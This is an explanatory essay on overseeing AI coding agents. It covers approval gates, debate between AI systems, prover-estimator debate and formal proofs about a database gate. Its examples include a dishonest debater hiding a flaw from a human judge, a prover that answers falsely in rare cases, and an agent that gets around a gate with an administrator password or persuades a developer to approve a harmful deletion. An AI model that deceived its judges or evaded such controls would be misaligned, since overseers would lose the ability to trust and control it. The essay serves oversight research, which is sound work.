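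It is often easier to list dangerous actions than dangerous states. An agent may not know that a folder marked "old" contains the only copy of a database, but the company using the agent knows which commands can erase a folder. The company can require approval for all of those commands, whatever the agent believes about the folder. If one step in 100 uses such a command, a 1,000-step task needs ten approvals rather than one for every step. This works well when the agent has a limited set of tools, but an agent that can use any website has too many possible actions to list.

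### How a weak judge can check a long argument

A person who has to approve a repair may be unable to judge it. In AI safety via debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, one AI system defends an answer, another attacks it, and a human judge decides which wins. The debaters narrow the argument down to one small point, so the judge does not have to follow all of it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The writer traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, which calls a library. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system uses a different version. The judge only has to check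 which version is installed.

If the critic knows where the mistake is and each round halves the argument, an argument with about a million steps can be narrowed to a single step in 20 rounds, and one twice as long takes only one more round. Debate therefore greatly reduces the human work that a large D creates. It does not reduce M, because people still have to ask about every objective they care about, and it leaves ε and δ unchanged.

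### Obfuscated arguments

The method fails if the critic knows that an argument is wrong but cannot find the mistake. Barnes reported in 2020 that this problem, called obfuscated arguments, arose naturally in experiments.

For example, suppose a number is the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, splits the smaller numbers into ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. The critic knows that at least one of these claims is false but cannot tell which. Each time the critic chooses a range, the debater splits it again. The debate will probably end at a number that is not a factor, and the dishonest debater will win.

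An earlier method, doubly-efficient debate, avoids this by making the debater write out the whole argument in enough detail for a person to check any part. For a large program, that would mean explaining how every piece of the code works.

Prover-estimator debate makes the dishonest debater find the mistake instead. The prover splits a claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this until they reach a claim that a person can judge. In each round, the prover is rewarded only if it gets the direction of the error right.

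Suppose the prover makes ten claims, one of which is false, but neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the mistake among ten more claims in the next round, the estimate is off by 0.01, so the prover gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw it cannot find.

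### What prover-estimator debate proves

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can earn a minimum reward against any estimator. They also prove that, for every dishonest prover, some estimator with only moderately more computing power keeps the prover's average reward close to what its correct answers would earn. Training that reaches the game's equilibrium should therefore produce a prover that nearly always answers correctly. The original 2025 preprint had an error in this theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects.

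The result for honest provers assumes that they can answer every smaller claim they make, and that their arguments are stable. An argument has stability ρ (rho) if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability p of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρp of changing. For a conclusion with four supporting claims, ρ is 4 if it depends on all of them, and 2 if it still holds when any one of them is wrong. A coding agent could make its argument more stable by providing overlapping tests, so that the conclusion that the code works doesn't depend on any single test.

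Stability determines how much training the method needs. Suppose each claim splits into four and the debate has eight rounds, which is enough for an argument with 65,536 steps. Getting a useful training signal takes on the order of 2⁸, or 256, debates if ρ is 2, but on the order of 65,536 if ρ is 4, which is no better than checking steps at random. The proved bound on the estimator's computation also grows quickly with the number of claims per round, including a factor of 4,096 for four claims and more than a billion for ten.

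When an argument is unstable, the method errs toward rejecting it. A dishonest prover still cannot gain from the instability, but an honest prover may lose with a correct argument. A company might therefore reject some good repairs, which is usually better than accepting a dangerous one.

The guarantee is an average over the questions used in training, so it does not cover every question. A prover could answer falsely whenever a project's only backup is damaged and still be right almost all the time. Debate also assumes that people judge the final small claims correctly and that training comes close to the equilibrium. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a full safety case would require filling many more gaps.

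### Proof against a written specification

A mathematical proof usually depends on every step, so it is a poor fit for prover-estimator debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and debate only less precise claims.

Engineers can use the same approach for software by writing a specification, an exact statement of what a program must do, and then proving that the program meets it. A single proof can cover all 2⁴⁰ states of a task without listing them, so a large D is no longer an obstacle in itself. If the assumptions are correct, ε and δ are both zero for the proved property. M falls to the number of properties in the specification.

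Writing such proofs used to take specialists a lot of time, but AI systems can now do much of this work. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, according to their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Once a computer has checked a proof, people mainly need to confirm that the short statement it proves is the one they meant, and they don't have to read every line.

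Proving that a program meets its specification should therefore cost companies much less, and they may be able to do it for far more of their software. This also makes specifications easier to test. Developers can ask an AI system to find a program that meets the specification and still destroys a customer's records. Each such program reveals a gap in the specification.

The specification is still difficult to write. The Riemann hypothesis has had an exact statement since 1859, but nobody has an equally exact statement of what a company wants from its coding agent. Suppose the company requires a repair to leave every customer record unchanged. This prevents the agent from overwriting records with blanks, but also from correcting a wrong address. If the company allows changes that the customer requested, it has to define what counts as a request. Customer emails can be vague, sarcastic or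 forged, and no proof about the software can establish what the customer meant.

The easiest properties to specify are those of a small program that sits between the agent and the database. Engineers could prove that this program never deletes a record unless a named developer has approved the deletion and a second copy matches the original. They would not have to prove anything about the language model, so they would not need an exact specification of good judgement, which nobody can write.

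This guarantee assumes that the agent cannot get around the gate, for example by using an administrator's password or erasing the disk directly, and that the second copy is stored where the same accident cannot destroy it. The proof does not rule out the agent persuading a developer to approve the wrong deletion, or sending the whole database to a stranger without deleting anything.
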